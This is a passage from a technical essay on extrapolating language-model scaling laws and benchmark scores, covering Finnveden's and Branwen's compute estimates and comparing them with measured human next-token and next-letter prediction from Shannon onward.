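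The second figure is close to Branwen's 7 × 10^29 FLOP, but Finnveden meant it as a pessimistic case for a single benchmark, and he expected models to reach the crowdworkers' level much sooner if the trend held. Instead of using web text, he asked when a model would make as few mistakes as people on tests that people have taken. The scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions could help answer that question.

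## Finnveden's estimate from loss and benchmark scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden fitted curves relating GPT-3's benchmark scores to its loss, then used a scaling law to estimate how much compute each further fall in loss would take. This method doesn't require the human score on web text that Branwen needed and didn't have. But it adds the assumption that benchmark scores will keep improving as loss falls, much as they did for the models of 2020.

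### Why he plotted scores against loss

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. Finnveden rescaled the few-shot scores so that 0 stands for guessing and 1 for the best achievable score. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so 70% correct becomes 0.6 if a perfect score is possible. He then averaged the categories with equal weight. Averaging the individual benchmarks instead made progress seem to accelerate sharply at GPT-3, largely because arithmetic scores rose steeply at the end of the size range and arithmetic has ten benchmarks, while the average category has about 4.5.

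The maximum scores in Finnveden's forecast are partly guesses. Where he had a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he chose, "somewhat arbitrarily", a BLEU score of 55, which measures overlap with reference translations. A language-processing researcher objected in the comments that human scores on many of these tests mostly reflect ambiguous questions and annotators who disagree, so a model can match them without being as reliable as a careful person. "Near-best" in the forecast therefore means close to an estimated maximum on a fixed set of tests.

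Brown and colleagues plotted their results against model size. Finnveden rejected this approach because every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. The small models are therefore unusually good for their size, which makes the curve too flat, and extending it underestimates the gains from larger models. *Predictions for GPT-N*, another attempt to extend GPT-3's results to larger models, may show this effect. It finds that scores on LAMBADA, HellaSwag (choosing the sentence that best continues a description) and several other tests are levelling off, so a larger model would not do much better on them. Its author judged most of these trends by eye from eight points and advised readers to treat them only as an indication.

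Plotting against loss gets around the problem if two models with the same loss are about equally good at everything else, whether they got there through more parameters or more text. Finnveden calls this his crucial assumption, and some evidence supports it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2, and not on how long it had trained. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models on artificially generated maths problems. Models with the same training loss did about equally well whatever their size, even on problems harder than any they had trained on. Neither result concerns GPT-3's benchmarks, but both make it less likely that small models trained on a lot of text are systematically better or worse at other tasks than their loss suggests.

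A harder problem is that loss may approach an irreducible minimum. Scores plotted against loss would then be squeezed into a narrow range of losses, and their trend would stop meaning much. Finnveden expected scores to keep rising with compute anyway. Henighan and colleagues observed this, at least for images. They trained models to predict the pixels of small pictures and then retrained them to classify photographs. As the models grew, the pixel loss flattened out, but the classification error kept falling as a power law. They concluded that the "last few bits" of loss can contain a great deal of meaning.

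### Straight lines and S-curves

Most categories rose along fairly straight lines when Finnveden plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. A straight line cannot continue for long, since it eventually passes the maximum, so he also fitted sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that start near 0, rise fastest at 0.5 and flatten towards 1. With the logarithm of the loss on the horizontal axis, such a curve has the form

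score = 1 / (1 + (L / L₅₀)^k)

where L₅₀ is the loss at which the score reaches 0.5 and k sets the steepness. Close to the top, the remaining error shrinks as a power of the loss, and therefore as a power of compute. Each further tenfold increase in compute then removes about the same fraction of the errors that are left.

The sigmoid and the straight line give quite different estimates of the compute needed for the last gains in score. Suppose a category's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when compute increases 1,000 times. On a sigmoid, going from 0.9 to 0.95 takes about ten times more compute, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes almost 200 times more again. On a straight line through the same two points, the score goes from 0.9 to perfect with less than six times more compute.

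Finnveden preferred the sigmoid as a median guess. He suspected that it was more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the data still looked straight and the sigmoids bend quite soon. But he called this speculation, and it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend from noisy data in its lower half. He left three categories out of the straight-line fits because their curves were clearly not straight. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling had stayed flat and then risen sharply, and scores on ANLI, a set of questions chosen because they fooled language models, had barely started to improve.

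Branwen attributed the sudden jumps in arithmetic and unscrambling to the tokenizer, which cuts numbers and words into irregular chunks, so that a model has to memorize how the chunks are spelled before it can do an otherwise easy task. He predicted much smoother curves for models that read single characters. Finnveden also thought these tasks were easy once a model had learned the trick, and gave them little weight as evidence that scaling would bring surprises on broader tasks.

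### The combined law

To convert loss into compute, Finnveden didn't use the compute law, although it seems the obvious choice. He used a formula in which Kaplan and colleagues had joined their parameter law and their data law:

L = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of distinct text. The constants, from a table on page 11 of their paper, are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. The formula predicts the loss of a model that trains on its text until the test loss stops improving. It reduces to the parameter law when text is unlimited and to the data law when the number of parameters is unlimited. When both are limited, both terms add to the loss, so a large model with little text gains almost nothing from more parameters.

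Kaplan and colleagues chose this form partly because they expected the extra loss from having too little text to shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large, though they admitted that the theoretical support for this was weak. The formula fitted nearly all their runs very well, but the largest model in those runs was only about the size of GPT-2.

Training on every token once costs 6ND FLOP. The cheapest model for a given loss is therefore the one with the smallest product of N and D. Write A for the first term in the square brackets and B for the second. For the loss to be L, their sum must be

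A + B = L^(1/0.103) = L^9.71

Adding 1% to the parameters lowers A by about 0.74% of its value, because 0.076/0.103 is 0.74. Adding 1% to the tokens lowers B by 1% of its value. Both changes raise the compute by 1%, so at the cheapest point they must help equally, which means that

0.74 × A = B

A then makes up 57.5% of the sum and B 42.5%. Solving for N and D gives

N = 1.35 × 10^14 × L^(−13.2)

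D = 4.24 × 10^13 × L^(−9.7)

compute = 6ND = 3.4 × 10^28 × L^(−22.9) FLOP

The data needed grows as N^0.74, where N is the model's size, so a model ten times as large needs about 5.5 times as much text. The compute needed is proportional to the loss to the power of −22.9. The exponent is −20 in the compute law and −20.8 for the line on the GPT-3 chart. Halving the loss multiplies the compute by about 7.7 million, compared with 1.9 million on the GPT-3 line.

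These formulas also show that OpenAI did not train its eight models equally efficiently. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the most compute-efficient amount of text is about 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what it processed. For the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, it is about 1.5 billion, and that model processed roughly 200 times as much. The comparison is rough, because a small model needs to see its text several times, but it explains why Finnveden could not use the trend across model sizes without adjustment.

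### Why the compute law must fail

The compute law assumes that training compute C is divided between model size and tokens as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, so the number of tokens grows only as about C^0.27. A model can't learn from more distinct text than it processes, so the data law sets a lower limit on its loss. This limit falls only as C^(−0.026), because 0.095 × 0.27 is about 0.026, while the compute law predicts that the loss falls as C^(−0.05). The predicted loss therefore eventually drops below the limit, and at least one of the laws must be wrong there. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7.

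They wondered whether the crossing might mark the limit of what a Transformer could learn from text. In that case 1.7 nats would be roughly the irreducible loss of English, and no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 0.86. Finnveden adopted a more optimistic explanation that Henighan and colleagues proposed later in 2020. A small model has to pass over the same text several times to learn what it can from it, while a larger model learns more from each pass and needs fewer of them. The loss falls so fast in the compute law because larger models save these repeated passes, but the saving ends once a single pass is enough. From then on the only way to lower the loss is to train a larger model on more new text, and 6ND becomes the actual training compute.

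Henighan and colleagues tested part of this on models that predict small pictures pixel by pixel. They compared each model's loss, as it trained on more tokens, with the loss that a fully trained model reaches on the same amount of data. Larger models came closer to this limit, but none went below it. The GPT-3 models showed the same pattern on text, though Henighan and colleagues had to estimate the limit from a somewhat different dataset. They still called the explanation a plausible hypothesis and wrote that they did not know for certain how the conflict resolves. They also found that changing one exponent by 5% moves the crossing point a long way.

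That sensitivity affects Finnveden's post as well. He gave the crossing as around 10^12 parameters, in line with the estimate by Kaplan and colleagues, and assumed a single pass over the text beyond it. Their paper contains two sets of constants, one from fitting the parameter and data laws separately and one from fitting the combined law. Setting the cheapest 6ND equal to the compute from the compute law gives a different crossing for each:

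| | Constants from separate fits | Constants from the combined fit |
|---|---|---|
| αN and αD | 0.076 and 0.095 | 0.076 and 0.103 |
| Nc and Dc | 8.8 × 10^13 and 5.4 × 10^13 | 6.4 × 10^13 and 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Parameters at the crossing | 6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Loss at the crossing | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| Compute at the crossing, as a multiple of GPT-3's | 14 | 15,000 |
| Compute for a loss of 0.86 | 4.8 × 10^30 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP |

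The constants in the left column put the crossing near 10^12 parameters, but Finnveden used the ones in the right column for his forecasts. With those, the combined law doesn't require more compute than the compute law until the model is about 40 times larger. This hardly matters for the largest models, which lie beyond both crossings. The last row matters more. Finnveden noted that the left-column constants raised his estimates by a factor of two to five, and he treated this as the minimum uncertainty in them.

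The combined law can also underestimate compute because it assumes a single pass is enough, even for models that still need more. Finnveden calculated that GPT-3 used about six times the compute the law requires for its loss, and attributed the gap to the extra passes a model of that size still needs. He thought the law was unlikely to underestimate compute by more than this factor at larger scales. The formula predicts a loss of 1.66 nats for a model with GPT-3's parameters and text, and a measured loss of about 1.80, only 8% higher, would produce the factor of six. With the 1.73 that Branwen used, the factor would be 2.5.

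### The compute for a loss of 0.86

Putting Branwen's human level of 0.86 into the combined law gives

N = 1.35 × 10^14 × 0.86^(−13.2) ≈ 10^15 parameters

D = 4.24 × 10^13 × 0.86^(−9.7) ≈ 1.8 × 10^14 tokens

compute = 6 × N × D ≈ 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP

That is about 3.4 million times GPT-3's compute, with about 5,600 times as many parameters and 600 times as many tokens. Branwen got 2.2 million from the GPT-3 line, so allowing for the change in the law at larger scale, as Finnveden wanted, raises the estimate by only about 60%. The other set of constants would give 15 million, seven times Branwen's estimate. These differences are small compared with the factor of 50 between the estimates for halving the loss and halving the perplexity.

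The agreement is weak evidence that either number is right, because both laws come from OpenAI's 2020 experiments, both omit an irreducible loss, and both calculations here start from the same guess that a person's loss is half of GPT-3's.

Finnveden doesn't seem to have published a compute estimate for human-level text prediction. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* deals only with benchmarks. But Kokotajlo wrote in a discussion of AI forecasts that, according to data he had from Finnveden, the trend would reach human level on text prediction at about "10e15" parameters and "10e15" data points. He probably meant 10^15, although 10e15 is literally 10^16. Under the combined law, a model with 10^15 parameters trained on 10^15 tokens would have a loss of 0.82, close to Branwen's target, and would take 6 × 10^30 FLOP to train. With 10^16 of each, the loss would be 0.69 and the compute about two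 billion times GPT-3's.

On the likelier reading, the parameter count matches the calculation above, while the token count is about five times higher, which may just be rounding. The match suggests that Finnveden's data included a human level close to 0.86. If he took that level from Branwen, Kokotajlo's figures come from applying a second scaling law to the same guess, so they are not independent support for it.

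The 10^30 FLOP in Finnveden's pessimistic case for LAMBADA probably has a similar origin, because under the combined law, halving GPT-3's loss takes 4 × 10^29 FLOP if the loss starts at 1.80 and 10^30 FLOP if it starts at 1.73.

### The benchmark forecast

For the benchmarks, Finnveden looked at where his curves come close to the top score, which did not require an estimate of human-level loss. He concluded that near-best scores would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but thought that another hundredfold might be. His main estimate of five to six orders of magnitude assumed that developers kept scaling up the same kind of model. He was inclined to reduce it by about one order of magnitude to account for better software and possible shortages of text.

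The combined law gives the loss, size and text that go with these multiples:

| Compute multiple | FLOP | Loss (nats per token) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.23 | 9 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^28 | 1.00 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^29 | 0.91 | 5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

Even the last row is above 0.86. If both Finnveden and Branwen were right, a model would nearly reach the ceiling on these tests somewhat before it predicted web text as well as a person does. That order is plausible, because many of the tests have short answers that depend on knowledge or on following a passage, and most of the difficulty of predicting web text comes from other things.

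The number of training tokens required was a more immediate problem than Finnveden's conclusion suggests. He estimated that the Common Crawl text Brown and colleagues described came to a little over 10^12 tokens, so his central range requires 40 to 100 times as much. More of the web might supply 10 to 100 times as many words, probably of lower quality. Google had scanned more than 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each would come to about 4 × 10^12 words of good text. The speech on YouTube would add about 10^12 words, and the video itself would add far more data, though a model would learn less from each byte. He was fairly confident that developers could get ten times beyond Common Crawl, and would not have been shocked if poorer data made training up to ten times more expensive after that. A tenfold increase would cancel the whole reduction he had made for better software.

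He added other reference points to his charts, including the price of each training run and the number of parameters at which Ajeya Cotra's brain-based forecast expected AI to transform the economy. He expected less from a model with near-best scores. He thought it could be adapted to automate work such as customer service and routine research assistance, but would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

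### How PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 compared with the curves

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, added PaLM's scores to his chart without refitting the curves. The average over all categories fell on the trend. PaLM did better than the curve on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and made impressive but not very surprising gains on ANLI. It matched the curve on common sense and reading comprehension, and fell below it on factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to.

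Finnveden's caveats show that the test was less strict than it looks. Google hadn't reported a loss that he could use for PaLM, so he estimated it from the model's size and training text, using the scaling law he was trying to test. Two years of better training methods should also have put PaLM above a curve fitted to models from 2020, so an average exactly on the curve might mean that scaling improved scores a little less than he expected. However, he had plotted GPT-3 at its measured loss, which was higher than the law predicts. If PaLM's loss was also higher than predicted, the curve should have predicted lower scores for it, and PaLM did better by comparison than it seems to have done.

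Branwen was not surprised by the result, because Google had scaled PaLM much as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. By then DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had shown that this method used compute inefficiently, and Finnveden called his reliance on it "pretty shaky".

In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, and converted the horizontal axis to the newer Chinchilla formula. Neither developer had published the model's training compute. For PaLM-2 he used a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 23 times GPT-3's. The results closely resembled PaLM's, with the average near the trend and the same categories above and below it. For GPT-4 he used an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the benchmarks in his set of more than twenty:

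| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choose the sentence that continues a description | 79% | 95% | on it |
| ARC (challenge set) | school science questions | 52% | 96% | above |
| WinoGrande | work out what a pronoun refers to | 78% | 88% | below |
| DROP | read a passage and do arithmetic with it | 37 | 81 | below |

DROP is scored out of 100, with partial credit. The average was again on the trend. Finnveden had expected slightly more from GPT-4, because OpenAI had presumably improved its methods since GPT-3 and had fine-tuned the model.

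Three models within two orders of magnitude of GPT-3 therefore scored about what he had forecast. That is a respectable record for curves drawn through eight models, and much better than that of the forecast that HellaSwag scores were levelling off. But these models test only the beginning of the extrapolation. GPT-4 came close to the roughly 95% that people score on HellaSwag and had little left to gain on ARC, with an increase in compute well below Finnveden's minimum of three orders of magnitude. It was still well below people on WinoGrande and DROP, where they score about 94% and 96%. His forecast was about a broad set of tests, so early success on two of them doesn't contradict it, but a single date for "the benchmarks" hides large differences between them.

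After this update, a reader concluded from the charts that models were less than two orders of magnitude from 95% of the maximum. Finnveden preferred a version fitted only to GPT-3 and PaLM, which put an average of 90% about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. Starting from 2023 models, that puts 95% at around 10^28 FLOP, slightly below the lower end of his original range, 3 × 10^28.

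It is now hard to use the same tests to check whether the curves hold that far. In 2022 Finnveden described the tests as almost solved and recommended harder ones, such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects. In 2023 he called the four benchmarks reported for GPT-4 almost saturated. Developers of the newest models mostly leave these benchmarks out of their reports. When a score is already around 95%, mistakes in the answer key can affect it as much as another tenfold increase in compute.

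## How well people predict text

Finnveden didn't need a figure for how well people predict web text, but Branwen's estimate depends on one. Half of GPT-3's loss is 0.86 nats per token, or about 0.31 bits per character. Because the GPT-3 line raises the ratio of GPT-3's loss to the human loss to the power of 20.8, a modest error in the human figure changes the compute multiple by orders of magnitude. Researchers have measured human prediction since 1951, mostly by having people guess letters, and none of the figures they settled on is close to 0.31.

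### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* described a way to measure how predictable English is by having a person guess the text. The person reads a passage up to some point and guesses the next letter until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. The alphabet has 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, with no capitals or punctuation.

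Shannon took 100 random passages of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, Dumas Malone's biography, and ran a similar test in which the subject already knew 100 letters. The subject could use a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter combinations and words. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that the only subject was Shannon's wife. With 100 letters of context, she guessed 80 out of 100 letters correctly on the first try and 7 on the second. The other 13 took between four and fourteen guesses.

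The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the counts, the twin could rebuild the passage by guessing as many times as each count indicates. The text is therefore exactly as unpredictable as the sequence of counts, which leads to two bounds on its entropy, the loss of a perfect predictor. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

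upper bound = −Σ q_i × log₂ q_i

lower bound = Σ i × (q_i − q_(i+1)) × log₂ i

Counting how many guesses a person needs for each letter gives only a range for their loss. Suppose someone gets 80% of letters on the first try and the other 20% on the second. If they were 80% sure of their first choice every time, their loss would be 0.72 bits per letter. If they were certain of six letters in every ten and torn equally between two options for the other four, it would be 0.4 bits. For Shannon's test with 100 letters of context, the range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

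Shannon's two bounds are on the entropy of English, and a person's loss can't be lower than that entropy. The bounds apply to her loss too if she is calibrated, meaning she is right 70% of the time when she is 70% sure. If she is badly calibrated, her loss could be far above the upper bound, and this wouldn't be visible in the counts. The lower bound therefore matters most for Branwen's estimate, because 0.31 is about half of the lowest loss consistent with the guesses of Shannon's subject.

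Her real loss was probably well above 0.6. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had a compression program play the game, because its exact loss can be calculated from its probabilities. The program's loss was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound after 10,000 characters of a Thomas Hardy novel, and 63% of the way after the whole novel. Mahoney assumed that a person's loss would be less than 60% of the way, and concluded that the entropy of English was below about 1.1 bits. The 60% is partly a guess, because the program was crude and looked only five letters back.

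### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that the two bounds don't generally meet at the true entropy, however many guesses an experimenter collects. They had people bet instead. Before each letter, the subject divides their whole capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares that the subject put on the letters that came up, the capital after n letters, starting from 1, is

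S = 27ⁿ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Taking logarithms gives the subject's loss:

bits per letter = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S

Someone who always spreads the money evenly ends with their starting capital and has a loss of 4.75 bits. Someone with a loss of 1.3 bits multiplies their capital by an average of 11 with every letter. This is the same loss used for language models, with the shares of the stake in place of the model's probabilities. Unlike guess counts, it includes a penalty for bad calibration.

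In one experiment, 12 Stanford students and professors bet on the same 75 letters from the Jefferson biography. They could read the book up to that point and spent about five hours each on the task. Their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter and averaged 1.59. Combining all 12 sets of bets reduced the loss to 1.25. In the other experiment, two people bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book and had losses of 1.26 and 1.30.

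Seventy-five letters is a very small sample, and an easy or difficult sentence could shift all 12 results together. Mahoney objects that people bet too much on unlikely letters, so their bets make English look less predictable than it seems to them. This is less of a problem for a human baseline than for estimating the entropy of English, because language models are also penalized for assigning probabilities poorly.

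This passage also allowed a comparison of people and models on the same text. Around 2017, before GPT-2 existed, a neural network trained on Wikipedia had a loss of 1.44 bits on the 75 letters after processing the earlier part of the book. When it kept updating its parameters as it processed the text, its loss was 1.31 bits, which was almost as good as the best of the 12 people and much better than their average.

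### Larger experiments online

Ren and colleagues tried the betting method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but most participants gave up before the end, so they returned to Shannon's game. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people in English-speaking countries, using 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each person got only as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so most sessions stopped before the end of the sentence.

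The chance of guessing a letter on the first try rose from below 20% with no context to nearly 80% with about 100 letters of context, much as it did for Shannon's subject. The upper bound fell to 1.41 bits at the 70th letter, the last position with plenty of data. A fitted curve gave an estimate of 1.39 bits with unlimited context, although the few data points beyond 70 letters lay below the curve.

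Ren and colleagues also used their large sample to check how reliable the small studies were. When they drew 100 sessions at a time from their data, the estimates ranged from about 1.12 to 1.47 bits and averaged 0.07 bits too low, because small samples often miss rare, very surprising letters. Shannon's figures at each context length came from 100 observations. Other small studies that Ren and colleagues list got upper bounds of 1.6 bits or more.

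Their final estimate of 1.22 comes from the 1,000 sessions that needed the fewest guesses. They selected these sessions because entropy measures the best possible prediction, and some participants were probably careless or not fluent. But a session can also need few guesses because the sentence was easy or the participant was lucky, and participants could have looked up the sentences online.

Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, show how much selection can affect the result. In January 2026 they ran the game with 184 Ukrainian volunteers and 136 sentences from recent news articles, showing the first 70 characters of each. They removed 30 suspiciously good sessions and then the worst 65% of the rest, which gave an upper bound of 1.20 bits. The bound is 1.83 bits if none of the poor sessions are removed, 1.38 if the worst half are removed, and 0.33 if the worst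 90% are removed. The last figure is close to Branwen's 0.31, but it comes from 67 sessions selected for doing well.

Lavreniuk and colleagues also tested language models on the same articles, which were newer than the models' training data. Google's Gemma 3 had a loss of 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion. Both fall between the lower and upper bounds on the volunteers' loss, 0.60 and 1.20, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models were better. It probably understates how well the models did, though, because they had to predict capitals and punctuation, which the volunteers didn't. The volunteers' lower bound also comes from a formula, Σ q_i × log₂ i, that gives smaller values than Shannon's. For a guesser who is right on the first guess 80% of the time and on the second 20% of the time, it gives 0.2 bits instead of 0.4.

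### The human perplexity of 12

Shen and colleagues (2017) extrapolated the figure of 12 for people on the One Billion Word Benchmark from people's ratings of sentences. It seems the most convenient baseline because it is already a perplexity, but they got it by extending a cubic curve fitted to several language models, the best of which was a small LSTM. A cubic curve can rise or fall steeply outside the range of its data, so even a good fit to the models would be weak evidence about a point far beyond them.

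The method also assumes that writing quality and prediction are linked in people the same way they are in weak models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* gives a reason to doubt this. People write more coherently than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting text. Writing coherently requires only one good way to continue a sentence, while predicting text well requires judging how likely each possible continuation is.

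Even this figure wouldn't mean that people predict text much better than GPT-3. A perplexity of 12 per word is 3.6 bits per word, or about 0.65 bits per character if a word takes 5.5 characters including the space. GPT-3's loss was 0.62 bits per character on its own mix of text.

### People and models guessing the same tokens

Researchers at Redwood Research avoided converting between letters and tokens by having people predict the next token, as a language model does. They published the results as a post in 2022 and later as *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. The text came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so it is much closer to what Branwen had in mind than a biography of Jefferson is.

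In the first game, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages, seeing the right answer before moving on. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, did better than every one of the 60 players. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still got between 26% and 32% right.

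Some of the gap came from unfamiliar tokens. The researchers had already excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answer was a token that players couldn't enter, such as a line break. When they also restricted the comparison to tokens that are whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

The share of correct guesses isn't a loss, but it does limit how low the loss can be. A calibrated person who is torn between k equally likely tokens is right one time in k and has a loss of ln k. The lowest loss that fits a success rate of 29% comes from a mixture of positions with three equally likely options (48% of them) and positions with four (52%):

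0.48 × ln 3 + 0.52 × ln 4 ≈ 1.25 nats per token

A calibrated person with a loss of 0.86 nats would have to get at least 43% of tokens right. The players' guesses imply a loss of at least 1.25, which on the GPT-3 line takes about 900 times GPT-3's compute. That alone reduces Branwen's multiple of 2.2 million by a factor of more than 2,000. The 1.25 figure is very generous to the players, because it assumes choices between a few equally likely tokens, which real text rarely offers. The same calculation for GPT-3, which gets 56% of tokens right, gives a minimum of 0.61 nats, about a third of its actual loss of 1.73.

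The second game was an attempt to estimate people's loss itself. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players saw a passage and two candidates, one from the original text and one that the smallest GPT-2 model had generated. They stated how likely it was that the first candidate was the original, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. Each answer gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for two tokens. Since all the probabilities add up to one, the probability of the right token is

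p(right token) = 1 / Σ [p(token) / p(right token)]

where the sum covers every possible token. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten generated tokens per passage, giving more weight to the ones that GPT-2 was less likely to generate. They also adjusted the scoring so that players couldn't gain by working out which token looked machine-made.

People did clearly worse than the smallest GPT-2, even though the method tends to underestimate high losses. The researchers didn't consider the result precise. It covered only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and part of the high loss probably came from people being bad at stating probabilities. But if people are worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, the parameter law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that their loss is above roughly 2.8 nats per token, or 1.0 bits per character. That is similar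 to the results of the letter experiments.

Older studies had similar results with other texts. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) found that the combined guess of 50 people listening to a podcast was right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In 1997, eight people filling in missing words got 26% right, though they could also see the words that followed.

### What each baseline implies for compute

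At four characters per token, the loss in nats per token is 2.77 times the loss in bits per character. The last column uses the GPT-3 line, on which GPT-3 has a multiple of 1.

| Human level | Bits per character | Nats per token | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's footnote | 0.31 | 0.86 | 2.2 million |
| Illustration, below Shannon's lower bound | 0.5 | 1.39 | 100 |
| Shannon's lower bound | 0.6 | 1.66 | 2.4 |
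| Main text of *The Scaling Hypothesis* | 0.7 | 1.94 | 0.1 |
| Mahoney's limit for English | 1.1 | 3.05 | 1/130,000 |
| Ren and colleagues, best sessions | 1.22 | 3.38 | 1/1,100,000 |
| Shannon's upper bound | 1.3 | 3.60 | 1/4,200,000 |
| Cover and King, average subject | 1.59 | 4.41 | 1/280,000,000 |

People are far ahead of GPT-3 only in the first two rows, and neither row comes from a measurement. The multiple is ten million times smaller at Shannon's upper bound than at his lower bound.

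The multiples in the table also depend on the number of characters per token. Branwen later counted about 4.36 on a sample of Common Crawl, the largest part of GPT-3's training mix. Using that number makes every multiple about six times smaller, except Branwen's, which starts from a loss per token. At Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, matching people then takes 0.4 times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.4 times.

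The fractions at the bottom of the table aren't reliable estimates of compute. They are within the range of compute that Brown and colleagues covered, but they rest on the assumption that people would have the same loss on GPT-3's test text as on a biography or a newspaper.

### Was GPT-3 already superhuman?

The participant in Kokotajlo's discussion who thought so had found a published range of 0.65 to 1.10 bits per character for people, and guessed that the real figure was 0.8 to 1.0. He suggested that GPT-3 could be ahead without being generally smarter than people, because much of the uncertainty in text comes from small, frequent choices of wording. People pay little attention to these patterns, but a model can learn them very well.

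Branwen, who thought GPT-3 was still well short of people, replied that the comparison was "apples & oranges" because the texts and units differed. He also doubted the result because he thought a model that predicted as well as people would need roughly as much logic and common sense as they have, and GPT-3 clearly had less.

He was right that nobody could make the comparison properly in 2020. The units are the easiest part to fix, since dividing by the number of characters puts both on the same scale, apart from the uncertainty over characters per token. The other differences matter more, but most of them make people look better than they would on GPT-3's test:

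- **Text.** Shannon found that his subjects did best on ordinary literary English and somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. A random web page may contain a price list or a string of usernames, so people would probably do worse on it than on Malone's biography.
- **Alphabet.** People in Shannon's game choose among 27 symbols. GPT-3 also has to predict capitals, digits and punctuation, and a person who had to do the same would almost certainly have a higher loss.
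- **Context.** This difference does favour GPT-3, which could use up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, while Shannon's subject had 100 letters. But Ren and colleagues' curve implies little gain after 70 letters, and the best of Cover and King's subjects still had a loss of 1.29 bits after having access to the book up to that point.

Branwen's 0.86 can be right only if people find web text at least twice as predictable as Shannon's subject found the biography at her lower bound. This is very unlikely, because people in the Redwood games predicted web text worse than models much smaller than GPT-3 did. Branwen couldn't have taken the games into account, because the post about them appeared two years after his footnote.

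GPT-3 was therefore very probably better than people at predicting ordinary web text on average, though not necessarily at every token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* notes that one can construct tasks on which people predict the next token better than any language model, and LAMBADA was meant to be such a task. But Branwen's calculation uses the average loss on GPT-3's general mix of text, where the tokens that people predict better are a small minority.

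### Which person?

People in the 2020 discussion usually treated "human level" as a single number. Kokotajlo asked about himself reading random internet text. In Cover and King's first experiment, the gap between the average person (1.59 bits) and the combined bets of all 12 people (1.25 bits) corresponds to a factor of about 150 in compute. That factor is large, but both figures are far above GPT-3's 0.62 bits.

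Reading speed also provides evidence about how well ordinary readers predict text. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the time readers spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that better language models used to match reading times more closely. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the more accurate models matched worse, because they gave high probabilities to words that surprised readers. An earlier study by Oh and Schuler found the best match with models trained on about two billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 processed in training.

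Reading times measure what people expect as they read, not what they could work out if they tried. Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory, though they call the evidence for this preliminary. By age 12, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words, while Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. A model is therefore likely to have learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can also retrieve the exact wording of a passage from thousands of words earlier.

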